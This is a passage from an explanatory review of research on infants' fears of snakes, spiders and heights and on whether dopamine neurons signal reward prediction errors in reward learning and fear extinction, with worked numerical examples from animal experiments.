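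Denzer (2018), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, a commentary on the study, pointed out a problem with the idea of carry-over. If the snakes had made the fish more arousing, the infants should have reacted more to fish shown among snakes, but they reacted to fish almost equally in both studies. Their reaction to snakes, however, was much weaker when there were fish among them. Different infants took part in the two studies, and the groups were small, so chance could explain some of this. The snake result needs to be replicated before it can support strong conclusions.

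Denzer also objected that the spider pictures were more complex than the flowers, and that pupils widen when there is more to process. Hoehl and colleagues acknowledged that they had not matched the pictures perfectly for complexity. They also considered that animals in general might arouse infants, which would explain why both the fish and the spiders did. Denzer also doubted that spiders had ever been dangerous enough to primates for a special fear of them to evolve.

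Even a perfect result would show arousal rather than fear, because pupils also widen for pleasant things. In one experiment that Hoehl and colleagues cite, seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for frightened ones. Like an unsigned prediction error, pupil dilation doesn't distinguish good from bad, so testing for fear requires a measure that moves in opposite directions for pleasant and unpleasant things.

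The startle blink is supposed to be such a measure, because people blink harder at a sudden flash or noise while looking at something unpleasant. Penn State's *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* describes a 2016 study in which Thrasher and LoBue tried it on infants of six to nine months. The infants watched videos of snakes or elephants while hearing a happy or a frightened voice, and occasionally the screen flashed white. They blinked less strongly during the snake videos, especially with the frightened voice, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they disliked the snakes. Hoehl and colleagues found this result difficult to interpret, partly because the snakes and elephants differed in colour and brightness, and because startle is awkward to measure in infants. Still, the result does not support the idea that infants find snakes unpleasant.

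Young children also show little fear of snakes and spiders. Nine-month-olds try to grab moving snakes on a screen. Children between 18 and 36 months old who met a live snake and a live spider in tanks were keen to look at them and showed little fear. Coss and Charles, who favour the view that humans evolved a sensitivity to snakes, agree that open fear of live snakes usually appears only after the second year. In their own experiment, infants of 7 to 15 months hesitated and poked at jars with snake-scale or leopard patterns more often than at plaid or plain jars. But the infants then picked the jars up, so the patterns made them cautious at most.

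The evidence is against a proposal by some psychologists that children are born with a full fear of snakes, that harmless encounters then remove it, and that phobias occur in people for whom this fails. Such a fear would be an ideal example of experience refining an innate response. Hoehl and colleagues note that the proposal is consistent with toddlers' calm reactions to snakes only if most children have got used to snakes by 18 months. Its proponents would also have to explain why even younger infants reach out to touch snakes.

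LoBue and Adolph propose calling an infant's reaction fear only when it includes a negative emotion and at least one other sign, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and when it grows with the threat. This is a sensible standard for infants, and LoBue (2020) argues more broadly against relying on any single measure. By that standard, neither the pupil dilation in Hoehl's study nor infants' behavior on the visual cliff shows fear. But the standard cannot rule out an inborn bias to learn a fear, because an animal with that bias may show no fear before it learns. Cook and Mineka's monkeys readily reached over the toy snakes before they saw the tapes, so they would have failed LoBue and Adolph's test, though they turned out to be biased toward learning to fear snakes. Children may likewise learn to fear snakes from their parents because evolution has made that fear easy to learn, so the summary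 of the review in Child & Family Blog offers a false choice when it attributes these fears to parents rather than evolution.

*Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* also raises the concern that laboratory studies may exaggerate how much of this is inborn, because a picture on a plain screen leaves out most of what a child would meet outdoors. The paper still allows for both inborn and learned processes in primates. Capuchin monkeys give alarm calls at live snakes when only a month old, and later learn to tell one predator from another.

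### Which fears experience could refine

Reinforcement learning can refine a fear only if some fear exists before the learning starts. The clearest example of an innate fear in human infants is the fear of loud noise, which has a negative effect from birth. A baby can then learn which noises are harmless and which events predict something bad. But some of the decline in startle as noises are repeated is habituation rather than reinforcement learning. Loud noise may matter more as a primary punishment, from which the baby learns to fear other things.

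Wariness of strangers may be a second case. It often appears before any stranger has harmed the baby, and harmless visits could then reduce it in the same way that omitting the shock reduces fear of a tone. Psychologists have recorded the ages and contexts in which this wariness occurs, but those records do not show whether it fades in this way or because babies get used to visitors.

Babies seem to learn to avoid heights, but falls contribute so little to this learning that a prediction error about pain explains it poorly. The error might instead be about what the baby expects to see as it moves, which would make this the same kind of learning that Tolman's animals did without reward. If losing balance is unpleasant from birth, it could also act as a punishment at the edge of a drop, and the baby would learn to avoid drops without ever falling.

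Infants appear to start with a value at or near zero for snakes and spiders. Any fear they later have of these animals is entirely learned, often from someone else's fright. They inherit a tendency to look at them quickly and perhaps to learn to fear them quickly.

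## Whether dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error

If prediction errors refine any of these fears, some cells in the brain must compute those errors. The best-known candidates are the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. According to the dopamine hypothesis, a brief rise or fall in their firing represents the signed error of temporal-difference learning, and this signal updates the predictions stored in the regions their fibres reach. Recordings can show whether the firing matches the error, but testing whether it causes learning requires experiments that alter the firing.

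### Three findings in monkeys

The classic recordings come from single neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reported that dopamine neurons fired a similar short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple and when it received a little fruit juice. New sights and sounds also produced bursts, though usually only the first few times.

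In one task, a monkey learned to get juice by touching a lever when a small light came on. Over several days of training, the dopamine neurons' burst of firing moved from the juice to the light. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light. The monkey's brain must therefore have kept track of when the juice was due.

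The paper reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons responded. Dudhabhate and Costa apply this figure to the whole pattern of burst, transfer and dip, but the original paper gives it after describing responses to rewards and novel stimuli and before describing the transfer and the dip. The share of neurons that showed all three may therefore have been lower. The neurons that responded did so in fairly similar ways, which suggested that they all broadcast a single number, as temporal-difference learning requires.

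Schultz and colleagues also simulated the task, with a reward 20 time steps after a cue, and the model's prediction error matched the neurons' responses throughout training. To get the timing of the dip right, they had to assume that the cue starts a series of internal signals, one for each time step since it came on, and that the brain learns a separate weight for each signal. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods. The model also predicted a dip when a cue is left out from the middle of a series leading up to a reward.

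Even if dopamine activity closely matches reward prediction error, other brain regions might not use the signal. Earlier evidence suggested that dopamine matters for learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate these neurons, often in preference to food or sex, and they learn more slowly on drugs that block dopamine receptors. But such drugs act for far longer than a burst of dopamine activity. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review, reports that the natural responses last only one or two tenths of a second, so testing what they do requires an equally brief method.

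### Adding a burst to an expected reward

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used Kamin's blocking effect to test whether dopamine bursts cause learning. In blocking, animals learn little about a cue that is added to one that already predicts the reward. If this happens because the expected reward produces no dopamine burst, then an artificial burst should restore the learning.

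The experimenters gave rats' dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein and implanted an optical fibre above the ventral tegmental area, so that laser pulses made the neurons fire (a technique called optogenetics). Over 14 or 15 sessions, the rats learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. Each time a rat received sugar water on those days, the laser stimulated its dopamine neurons for one second. One control group received the laser at the same moments but lacked the protein. Another had the protein but received the laser between trials.

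A day later, the experimenters presented the lamp without sugar water or laser. On the first of three presentations, the rats that had received well-timed stimulation spent significantly more time in the port than either control group, which indicates that they had learned more about the lamp. Averaged over all three presentations, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The effect may have faded because each presentation was also an extinction trial.

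Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel the dip. They trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then gave them plain water or nothing, and fired the laser when the sugar water was due. The control rats soon responded much less to the sound, while the stimulated rats kept going to the port. In the tests where the rats got nothing, this difference lasted into the next day, when the laser was off. The stimulated rats still responded less than they had originally, perhaps because the stimulation only partly cancelled the natural dip.

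A larger reward also undoes blocking, so the laser might have worked by making the sugar water more rewarding. To test this, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats while they drank one of two flavours that they liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer it. The rats had not merely become fond of the port either, since they spent no more time there than the controls before the cue came on.

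The experiment is therefore good evidence that a burst at the time of reward is sufficient for learning. It does not show that natural learning needs such bursts, and a full second of laser pulses on one side of the brain only roughly imitates a natural burst. It also does not show whether the rats learned that the lamp was good or that sugar water followed it, since either would have sent them to the port.

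Later experiments support a causal role for dopamine neurons in learning. Dudhabhate and Costa report that briefly inhibiting these neurons has the effects of a negative prediction error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the second picture and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it.

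*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that learning in mice depended on dopamine activity at the outcome of a choice but not on activity at the cue. Temporal-difference learning predicts this, because an error at the outcome changes the value of the cue or choice that led to it, while an error at the cue changes the value of whatever came before the cue.

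### A circuit that could do the subtraction

None of this explains how dopamine neurons would obtain the error. When no reward arrives, the error is γV(next) − V(now), so a circuit must compare a prediction with the one it made a moment earlier. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint by Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), presents evidence for such a circuit between the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain.

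The researchers first trained mice with an artificial reward, stimulation of dopamine fibres in the accumbens, which they had calibrated to match the effect of a drop of water. One odour usually came before the stimulation, and another was followed by nothing. During training, dopamine release came to rise at the first odour, fall when the stimulation didn't come, and rise less in response to stimulation the odour had predicted. Accumbens neurons with D1 dopamine receptors also responded more and more to the first odour, and their response lasted through the trial, as a stored value should.

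Campbell and colleagues then stimulated the D1 neurons in mice that had learned no task, which was like setting V directly. Suppose γ is 0.9 and V jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0. The error is then +0.9 at the jump, −0.1 at each step while V stays high, and −1 at the drop. The dopamine neurons responded in much the same way, firing a burst when the stimulation began, settling slightly below their usual rate while it continued, and dipping when it stopped. The slight suppression matters because a circuit that measured only change would return to zero while the stimulation continued. From the size of the suppression, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one. This agrees with one earlier estimate from mice, but another was about 0.9.

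The circuit also seems to contribute when the reward is real. The experimenters used a drug to silence the same part of the accumbens in mice that had learned that an odour predicted water. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water grew much larger, while the response to unpredicted water did not change. This pattern would be expected if the dopamine neurons were no longer receiving the prediction.

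The responses the mice learned in the artificial task were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. The exact wiring is also unknown. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, yet stimulating them excited dopamine neurons within a tenth of a second, so the D1 neurons probably work by inhibiting other inhibitory cells. The results show that the brain has a circuit able to compute a temporal-difference error, but not how much natural learning depends on it.

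### Differences between dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons are more varied than they seemed in 1997. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, those that project to different regions differ in their genetic profiles and firing, and many don't appear to signal reward prediction error. In complex tasks, the firing of some tracks the animal's movements or its recent history of rewards. The reward prediction error signal is clearest in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens.

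Defenders of the hypothesis can restrict it to that pathway, or propose that different groups of neurons compute errors in different predictions. Campbell and colleagues found some support for the second option when they stimulated D1 neurons in two other parts of the striatum and saw the same kind of subtraction with somewhat different timing. But a theory that gives each group of neurons its own prediction can fit almost any recording unless it specifies in advance which neurons should carry which error. Campbell and colleagues also did not test the amygdala, which receives strong dopamine input and seems to play a different part in learning. So the best evidence for the hypothesis does not come from the pathway that matters most for fear.

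Neurons with the same target may also differ in how optimistic they are. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons together represent the whole range of likely rewards. On this distributional theory, some neurons give more weight to positive errors and others to negative ones. Suppose that a cue leads to food worth 1 half the time and to nothing the other half. With a single learning rate, the cue's average value is 0.5. Now suppose that one neuron's prediction has a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones. It settles where the upward and downward steps balance:

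0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.75, or V = 0.25 if the two rates are swapped. If food worth 0.6 then arrives, the optimistic neuron has an error of −0.15 and its firing dips, while the pessimistic one has an error of +0.35 and fires a burst. In recordings from mice, Dabney and colleagues found that neurons did switch from dips to bursts at different reward sizes.

This is a problem for the idea that all dopamine neurons signal the same number, but each neuron would still signal a reward prediction error relative to its own prediction. The arrangement would also let an animal distinguish a gamble between 0 and 1 from a certain reward of 0.5, even when both have the same average. Campbell and colleagues suggest that neurons may similarly differ in γ. This mixture could explain why animals and people discount the near future steeply and the far future less so, which a single γ cannot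 explain.

### Ramps

In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The simple theory predicts no ramp. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a reward worth 1 lies ahead, the learned values at the last four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each value is nine tenths of the next, so the prediction error is zero at every step. Some researchers concluded that the ramps reflect value itself, or motivation.

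Samuel Gershman replied in 2014 that a prediction error can also ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. If the values at those steps were 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, for example, the errors would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05, then 0.13, then 0.20. Dudhabhate and Costa consider this a simple adjustment that leaves the learning rule unchanged. But the errors would have to persist, even though learning should shrink them. They could persist if the animal represents its distance from the goal in a way that prevents it from learning the exact values. The debate continues, but ramps alone are no longer strong evidence against the hypothesis.

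### Learning without a change in value

Experiments in which the reward changes but is just as good as before pose a harder problem. If grape-flavoured sugar water replaces an equally pleasant cherry flavour, r is the same and the reward prediction error is zero. Yet Chang, Gardner and colleagues found that rats learn from such a change, and that suppressing brief dopamine signals prevents this learning as well as learning from an added reward.

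*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together, with and without rewards. "Model-free" learning stores only how good a cue is, not what follows it. If the artificial bursts had been model-free errors, the cues before them should have gained value, but they did not. The rats instead associated the cues with whatever came next, even when it was another cue with no value. Steinberg's rats may likewise have gone to the port because the lamp made them expect sugar water, and not because the lamp itself had become attractive.

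In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the reward before the cue, reversing the usual order. The animals learned how the cue related to that particular reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue abolished this learning. Control tests showed that the inhibition had made the cue neither aversive nor less noticeable. If it had acted as a negative error about value, it might have made the cue aversive.

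One response is to keep the prediction error but not restrict it to reward. Dopamine would then also signal errors about which reward arrives or which event comes next, and Tolman's animals, which learned without rewards, would no longer be an exception. Another response is to propose that the brain stores several values in parallel, such as one for each kind of reward. This could also explain why making a particular food less desirable immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, as Dudhabhate and Costa report, whereas a single stored value would change only after new experience with the food. These broader versions fit more of the evidence, but they give up the simple original claim that dopamine signals only how much better or worse things went than expected.

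### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that an animal learns from each reward which events tended to come before it. Their theory, known as ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), differs from temporal-difference learning, in which the animal learns what to expect after a cue.

Suppose that a tone sounds 20 times in an hour and food arrives 10 times, always just after a tone. Looking back from the food, the animal finds that a tone came first every time, so the probability of a tone given food is 1. To decide whether to approach when it hears the tone, it needs the probability of food given a tone. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

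P(food given tone) = P(tone given food) × rate of food ÷ rate of tones

This gives 1 × 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The animal updates the backward association only when food arrives, but updates the overall rates of food and tones continuously. It must also allow for coincidence, because a sound that never stops will come before every meal without causing any of them. In the theory, the animal therefore compares how often the tone precedes food with how often the tone occurs anyway.

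In ANCCR, dopamine controls how much the animal learns from an event and does not carry the difference between received and predicted reward. The theory can also produce the familiar bursts and dips, so the 1997 findings are consistent with both accounts. The two accounts differ on when the dip should first appear. In temporal-difference learning, a tone that has gained value must produce a negative error when its reward does not come, so the burst and the dip should develop together. In ANCCR, a missing reward has no meaning for the animal until it has learned the association well, so the dip should appear later than the burst.

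In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in mice that received sugar water after only half of the tones. The dopamine response to the tone emerged after an average of about 25 unrewarded tones, and the dip after about 107. The response to the tone had reached 95 per cent of its final size before the dip reached half of its own, which suggests that the dip did not appear later only because it was smaller and harder to detect. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model could explain the delay if the mice learned that the tone predicted the reward before they learned when the reward would come.

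### Ten times the spacing

The same study's main finding is about how much an animal learns from each reward. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received a little sugar water about a second later. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six a day, 600 seconds apart. Burke and colleagues judged that a mouse had learned when it consistently licked in response to the tone, before the sugar water came.

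| Wait between trials | Trials before the mice licked at the tone |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |

Making the wait ten times longer cut the number of trials the mice needed to about a tenth. They needed about 94 minutes of waiting in total with 60-second waits and about 88 minutes with 600-second waits. With the longer waits, dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials (3.6 instead of 36).

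For example, suppose that when pairings come a minute apart, each one closes 1 per cent of the gap between V and the reward (α = 0.01). After an hour and 60 pairings, V has risen from 0 to 0.45. With pairings ten minutes apart, the hour contains only six. If α were still 0.01, V would reach only 0.06, but if α is ten times larger, at 0.10, V reaches 0.47. The animal then learns about as much in an hour on either schedule, so the 54 extra pairings in the first schedule add almost nothing.

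Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the advantage of long waits between trials. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly as mice given 50, even if they then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. The advantage therefore did not come from having few trials a day or from spending more time in the apparatus without reward. Playing other tones during the long waits did not slow learning. Giving the mice chocolate milk during the waits slowed it only slightly, which suggests that learning depends mostly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

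A further experiment separated the interval between rewards from the interval between tones. When sugar water followed only half of the tones, the rewards came twice as far apart, but the tones kept their usual spacing. The mice needed about 45 rewarded trials to learn, roughly half the usual number, so leaving out half of the rewards did not increase the total learning time.

The rule also held for shocks. When the time between shocks was three times as long, mice learned to freeze at the cue after a third as many pairings. If the same is true outside the laboratory, an animal should learn more from one isolated injury than from one in a rapid series. The rule failed at the longest interval. With an hour between trials, mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

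ANCCR predicts this proportional rule. To convert backward associations into forward ones, the animal must calculate the associations and the overall rates over the same period. It updates the rates continuously but the associations only at rewards, so if rewards become ten times rarer, each one must count ten times as much. In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α can take any value and need not depend on the time between rewards.

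### How defenders of temporal-difference learning answer

Their best experimental reply concerns contingency, or how much a cue helps an animal predict whether a reward will come. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, had reported that dopamine changes with the contingency between a particular cue and its reward. This fits ANCCR, but temporal-difference learning might explain it too.

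*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) compared two ways of giving mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a separate cue came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. These results conflict with ANCCR, according to the study, but fit temporal-difference learning if the wait between trials can have a value. Extra rewards that arrive without warning make the wait more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cue worth 1, the prediction error at the cue is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 if the wait is worth 0, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.5 if the wait is worth 0.4. When a separate cue comes before the extra rewards, the model can attribute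 them to that cue and give the wait a lower value, provided that it represents the wait in a suitable way.

The contingency study appeared before the spacing result and does not address it. Burke and colleagues did test a temporal-difference model in which the wait could gain value, but it could not reproduce the proportional rule with the settings they tried.

A more promising answer is that the spacing result concerns the learning rate, not the error that dopamine neurons are supposed to signal. The neurons could compute the same error as before while another process makes α larger when rewards are rare. Burke and colleagues tested this by building their rule for α into a temporal-difference model. The resulting model fitted the behaviour approximately, but it still needed more total time to learn when rewards were far apart, and it did not match the final size of the dopamine responses.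 On their statistical measure it had about a sixteenth of the support that ANCCR had, a clear but not decisive disadvantage. They also object that adding the rule by hand does not explain it. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that the temporal-difference account is incomplete.

### The version that survives

The evidence supports a narrower hypothesis than the one Schultz and colleagues proposed. In many dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, brief changes in firing behave like the difference between received and predicted reward, at least in simple tasks. Adding a burst of firing at the moment of reward is enough to produce learning, and the connections between the accumbens and the midbrain can subtract predicted reward from received reward. The same signals probably also carry errors in predicting which reward or event will arrive.

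It is much harder to defend the idea that all dopamine neurons send one number about value and that the brain multiplies this number by a fixed learning rate. Even the narrower version could be wrong if retrospective learning explains the bursts and dips as well as the spacing. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it.

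## Dopamine when pain comes, or fails to come

Most of the evidence that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors comes from animals learning about juice, water or sugar. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the absence of an expected shock also counts as better than predicted. If dopamine carries one signed error for both good and bad outcomes, the neurons that fire for unexpected juice should also fire when an expected shock does not come.

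The rule also predicts that this firing should fade. Suppose a tone has a value of −1 after conditioning and α is 0.3. The first missing shock gives an error of +1, the second +0.7 and the third +0.49, and by the tenth the error is only about +0.04. The neurons should therefore fire strongly early in extinction and hardly at all late in it, although the mouse hears the same tone without a shock every time. They should also fire less than usual when a shock comes without warning and when the feared tone begins, because both events are worse than the mouse expected.

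### Firing at a missing shock

Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning*, tested the prediction in mice that had learned to freeze at a tone that always ended in a foot shock. The next day they played the tone without the shock and recorded neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 11 mice. They classed 40 of the neurons as probable dopamine neurons. Over the first ten tones, 10 of the 40 fired more when the shock was due, and none fired less. Over the last ten tones, only 3 fired more.

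Before conditioning, only 1 of the 43 neurons responded to the end of a sound, so the firing was not simply a response to a sound ending. The mice also froze as much just after the tone as during it, so a sudden movement doesn't explain the firing.

In a further experiment, the researchers could be sure they were recording from dopamine neurons because they had given those cells a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. In ten mice, the neurons' combined signal rose when the expected shock did not come, but only early in extinction. Mice with larger early rises tended to lose more of their freezing by the end of the session, with a correlation of 0.83. Some mice could have shown larger signals because the optical fibre sat closer to active neurons, but then the size of their responses to reward should also have correlated with extinction. That correlation was only 0.32 and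 not statistically significant. With ten mice, however, the true correlation between the omission signal and extinction could be much weaker than 0.83.

The neurons' responses to the tone fit the theory less well. If dopamine neurons signalled a single signed error, their firing should dip when a feared tone begins. But of the 40 neurons, 2 fired more during the tone, 3 fired less, and the average firing rate did not change. Salinas-Hernández and colleagues suggest that the responses were weak because the mice heard only one tone. Dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a dangerous tone when the animal also has to recognise a safe one.

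Earlier studies had found much smaller responses when a puff of air failed to arrive. One reason may be that a puff followed the cue on only 25 to 90 per cent of trials. If a puff counts as −1, such a cue is worth between −0.25 and −0.9, and a missing puff gives an error of +0.25 to +0.9 instead of +1. Another possible reason is that a puff is milder than a shock. In one of the studies, the neurons responded to a missing puff only in a setting that offered little reward, so the response depends on the surroundings as well as the cue.

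### Silencing and exciting the neurons

To test whether extinction depends on this signal, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues used light to silence the dopamine neurons of seven mice each time a shock failed to come. These mice kept freezing at a high level throughout the session. Seven control mice that received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein stopped freezing as usual, and so did eight whose neurons were silenced between tones instead. The next day, the first seven mice froze at the first tone as much as they had at the start of extinction, so they seem to have learned almost nothing. Their fear then extinguished at a normal rate with the light off.

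Exciting the neurons at the same moment had the opposite effect. Seven mice that received this extra burst stopped freezing sooner than two control groups of seven, and they froze less the next day. When the researchers returned the mice to the chamber where they had received the shocks, all three groups froze strongly again. The extra dopamine therefore strengthened what the mice learned about safety without erasing the fear, which fits the later version of the Rescorla-Wagner model that includes a separate safety link.

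These results show that the dopamine signal matters for extinction, but not that it is a signed error. An artificial dopamine burst when the expected shock doesn't come could also speed extinction by raising the learning rate, as an unsigned error does in Pearce and Hall's theory.

Both signals may exist in the ventral tegmental area. *Dopamine in Fear Extinction* (Salinas-Hernández and Duvarci, 2021) reviews a study by Cai and colleagues in which dopamine neurons near the midline carried the error that drives extinction. Those further to the side also fired when the shock failed to come, but they signalled salience, which is how much an event matters, whether good or bad. The review also describes work in fruit flies, where the dopamine neurons that drive extinction are the ones that drive learning about reward, not punishment. In 2021 it was still unknown whether individual neurons in mammals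 drive both extinction and learning about reward.

### Dopamine and the reward neurons of the amygdala

A burst in the midbrain can reduce fear only by changing something elsewhere, and the basolateral amygdala is an obvious candidate. Some of its neurons start to respond to the tone late in extinction, just before freezing declines. Zhang and colleagues found that these "extinction neurons" overlap with the amygdala neurons that respond to reward, and that the two sets are functionally interchangeable. Dopamine fibres from the ventral tegmental area to the basolateral amygdala are active when an animal receives a reward or a cue for one. Salinas-Hernández and Duvarci also report that blocking either of the two main families of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2, in the basolateral amygdala with drugs impairs extinction learning but not later storage of the memory.

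Together these findings suggest how relief from pain could use the brain's reward system. The missing shock triggers a burst of dopamine, which reaches the reward-responsive neurons of the amygdala, and those neurons come to respond to the tone. *Dopamine D2/3 receptors and functional connectivity during fear extinction* (Roy, Vegelius and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent animal work that also supports a direct connection, indicating that dopamine fibres from the ventral tegmental area influence basolateral amygdala neurons through D1 receptors during extinction.

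An experiment by Luo and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this route. Silencing dopamine neurons when the shock did not come reduced extinction in their rats, as it had in mice in 2018. But silencing only the dopamine fibres in the amygdala at that moment did not impair extinction. Silencing the fibres in the nucleus accumbens left the learning intact but weakened the lasting memory, and silencing those in part of the prefrontal cortex improved extinction.

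Salinas-Hernández and Duvarci suggest that the few neurons carrying the error may project to a small part of the accumbens that the light missed. Alternatively, the signal may reach several regions, and losing one may not be enough to stop the learning. Timing could also explain the conflict between Luo's result and the drug studies. A drug blocks receptors for the whole session, while the light silenced the fibres only when the shock was due. The amygdala might need dopamine at some other moment, such as when the tone begins.

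Dopamine also has an effect in the amygdala that seems to work against extinction. Small clusters of intercalated cells lie between the basolateral and central amygdala and inhibit the output that produces freezing. Extinction depends on these cells, yet dopamine inhibits them, which should release the fear response. The review proposes that dopamine may mainly inhibit a neighbouring cluster that normally inhibits these cells, but this still needs to be tested.

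### A separate signal for learning threats

The tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, receives information about sounds and sights from the cortex, and input from the amygdala. Its dopamine comes mostly from neurons at the outer edge of the substantia nigra, a midbrain region beside the ventral tegmental area. These neurons don't supply the rest of the striatum or the amygdala. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, recorded the activity of these neurons' fibres while 13 male mice received five pairings of a tone with a foot shock.

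At first the fibres responded strongly to the shock and not to the tone. By the fifth pairing, the response to the shock had shrunk and a response to the tone had grown. The response had moved from outcome to cue, as it did with juice in the 1997 monkey study, but here the outcome was painful. In trained mice, a shock without warning also produced a larger response than a shock after the tone. When the researchers presented tones and shocks at unrelated times, no response to the tone developed. Measurements of dopamine release in eight more mice showed the same transfer.

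The researchers then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine supply to the tail and compared these mice with controls on several kinds of learning and memory.

| Task | Mice given the toxin | Control mice | Effect of the toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to fear a tone | 10 | 12 | Less freezing |
| Learning to fear a light | 7 | 6 | Less freezing |
| Remembering a fear learned before the toxin | 8 | 8 | No clear effect |
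| Learning to fear a place | 7 | 7 | No clear effect |
| Learning that a tone signals reward | 7 | 8 | No clear effect |

Mice therefore seem to need this dopamine while they learn to fear a particular cue, but not to remember the fear or to learn about reward. A modest effect could go undetected in groups of seven or eight mice, so the last three results do not rule out a smaller role for dopamine. In an earlier study, silencing the same fibres during conditioning left the learning intact but impaired the later memory. Zafiri and colleagues cannot explain the discrepancy.

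Their experiments with light support a role for these fibres in learning. Exciting the fibres during a weak shock made 12 mice freeze more at the tone than 8 controls, and silencing them during the shock made 7 mice freeze less than 6 controls. But exciting the fibres at the end of the tone without any shock produced no fear in 4 mice, and other mice did not avoid a place where the light switched on. This is a problem for the idea that the burst is itself the error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because an artificial negative error at the end of the tone should lower the tone's value even if no shock comes.

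The burst may work more like the learning rate α, which has no effect unless there is an outcome to learn from. Exciting the fibres during the tone, before the shock, also strengthened the fear. Zafiri and colleagues take this as support for an earlier proposal that dopamine in the tail increases a cue's associability.

### What is left of a single good-minus-bad signal

One signed error cannot describe dopamine activity in both the ventral tegmental area and the tail of the striatum. The ventral tegmental neurons that Salinas-Hernández and colleagues studied respond to rewards and to the absence of an expected shock, as a signed error requires. But the dopamine fibres in the tail respond strongly to shocks and only weakly to rewards, and a larger reward doesn't make them respond more.

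When Zafiri and colleagues left out half the shocks at random, the fibres in the tail showed no significant response to the omissions. The fibres therefore don't carry the same error with its sign reversed either, since that signal would fall when an expected shock fails to come. Zafiri and colleagues also report that dopamine neurons further back in the brainstem, which project to the central amygdala, signal an error for shocks but show no dip when a shock is missing.

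The tail signal is too specialised to be half of a single signed error. Two signals that only rise could add up to one if the first rose for anything better than expected and the second for anything worse. Earlier studies found, however, that the neurons carrying the tail signal respond to air puffs and loud tones but not to bitter tastes, which are also unpleasant. They appear to respond to threats from outside the body, not to bad outcomes in general.

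The later version of the Rescorla-Wagner model, which stores threat and safety separately, fits these findings better. Let T be the strength of the link between the tone and the shock, and S the strength of the link between the tone and safety. The tone's overall value is then V = S − T. Conditioning raises T to 1. When a shock fails to come, the error is

0 − (S − T) = T − S

Suppose this error changes only S, with α at 0.3. S rises to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.657, while T stays at 1. As S approaches T, the freezing and the burst at the missing shock both fade, and the mouse behaves as if it had forgotten the shocks. But if S applies only in the place where the mouse learned it, V falls back to −1 elsewhere and the mouse freezes again. On this model, dopamine in the tail would help to build T, and dopamine from the ventral tegmental area would build S. Extinction would then leave T unchanged,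 which would explain why the tail doesn't respond to a missing shock. The experiments are consistent with these separate roles but do not establish them.

Zafiri and colleagues note that dopamine fibres in the basolateral amygdala and the lower part of the nucleus accumbens respond to both painful and rewarding events. These responses look more like a signal of salience than an error in predicting good or bad outcomes.

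### When extinguished fear returns

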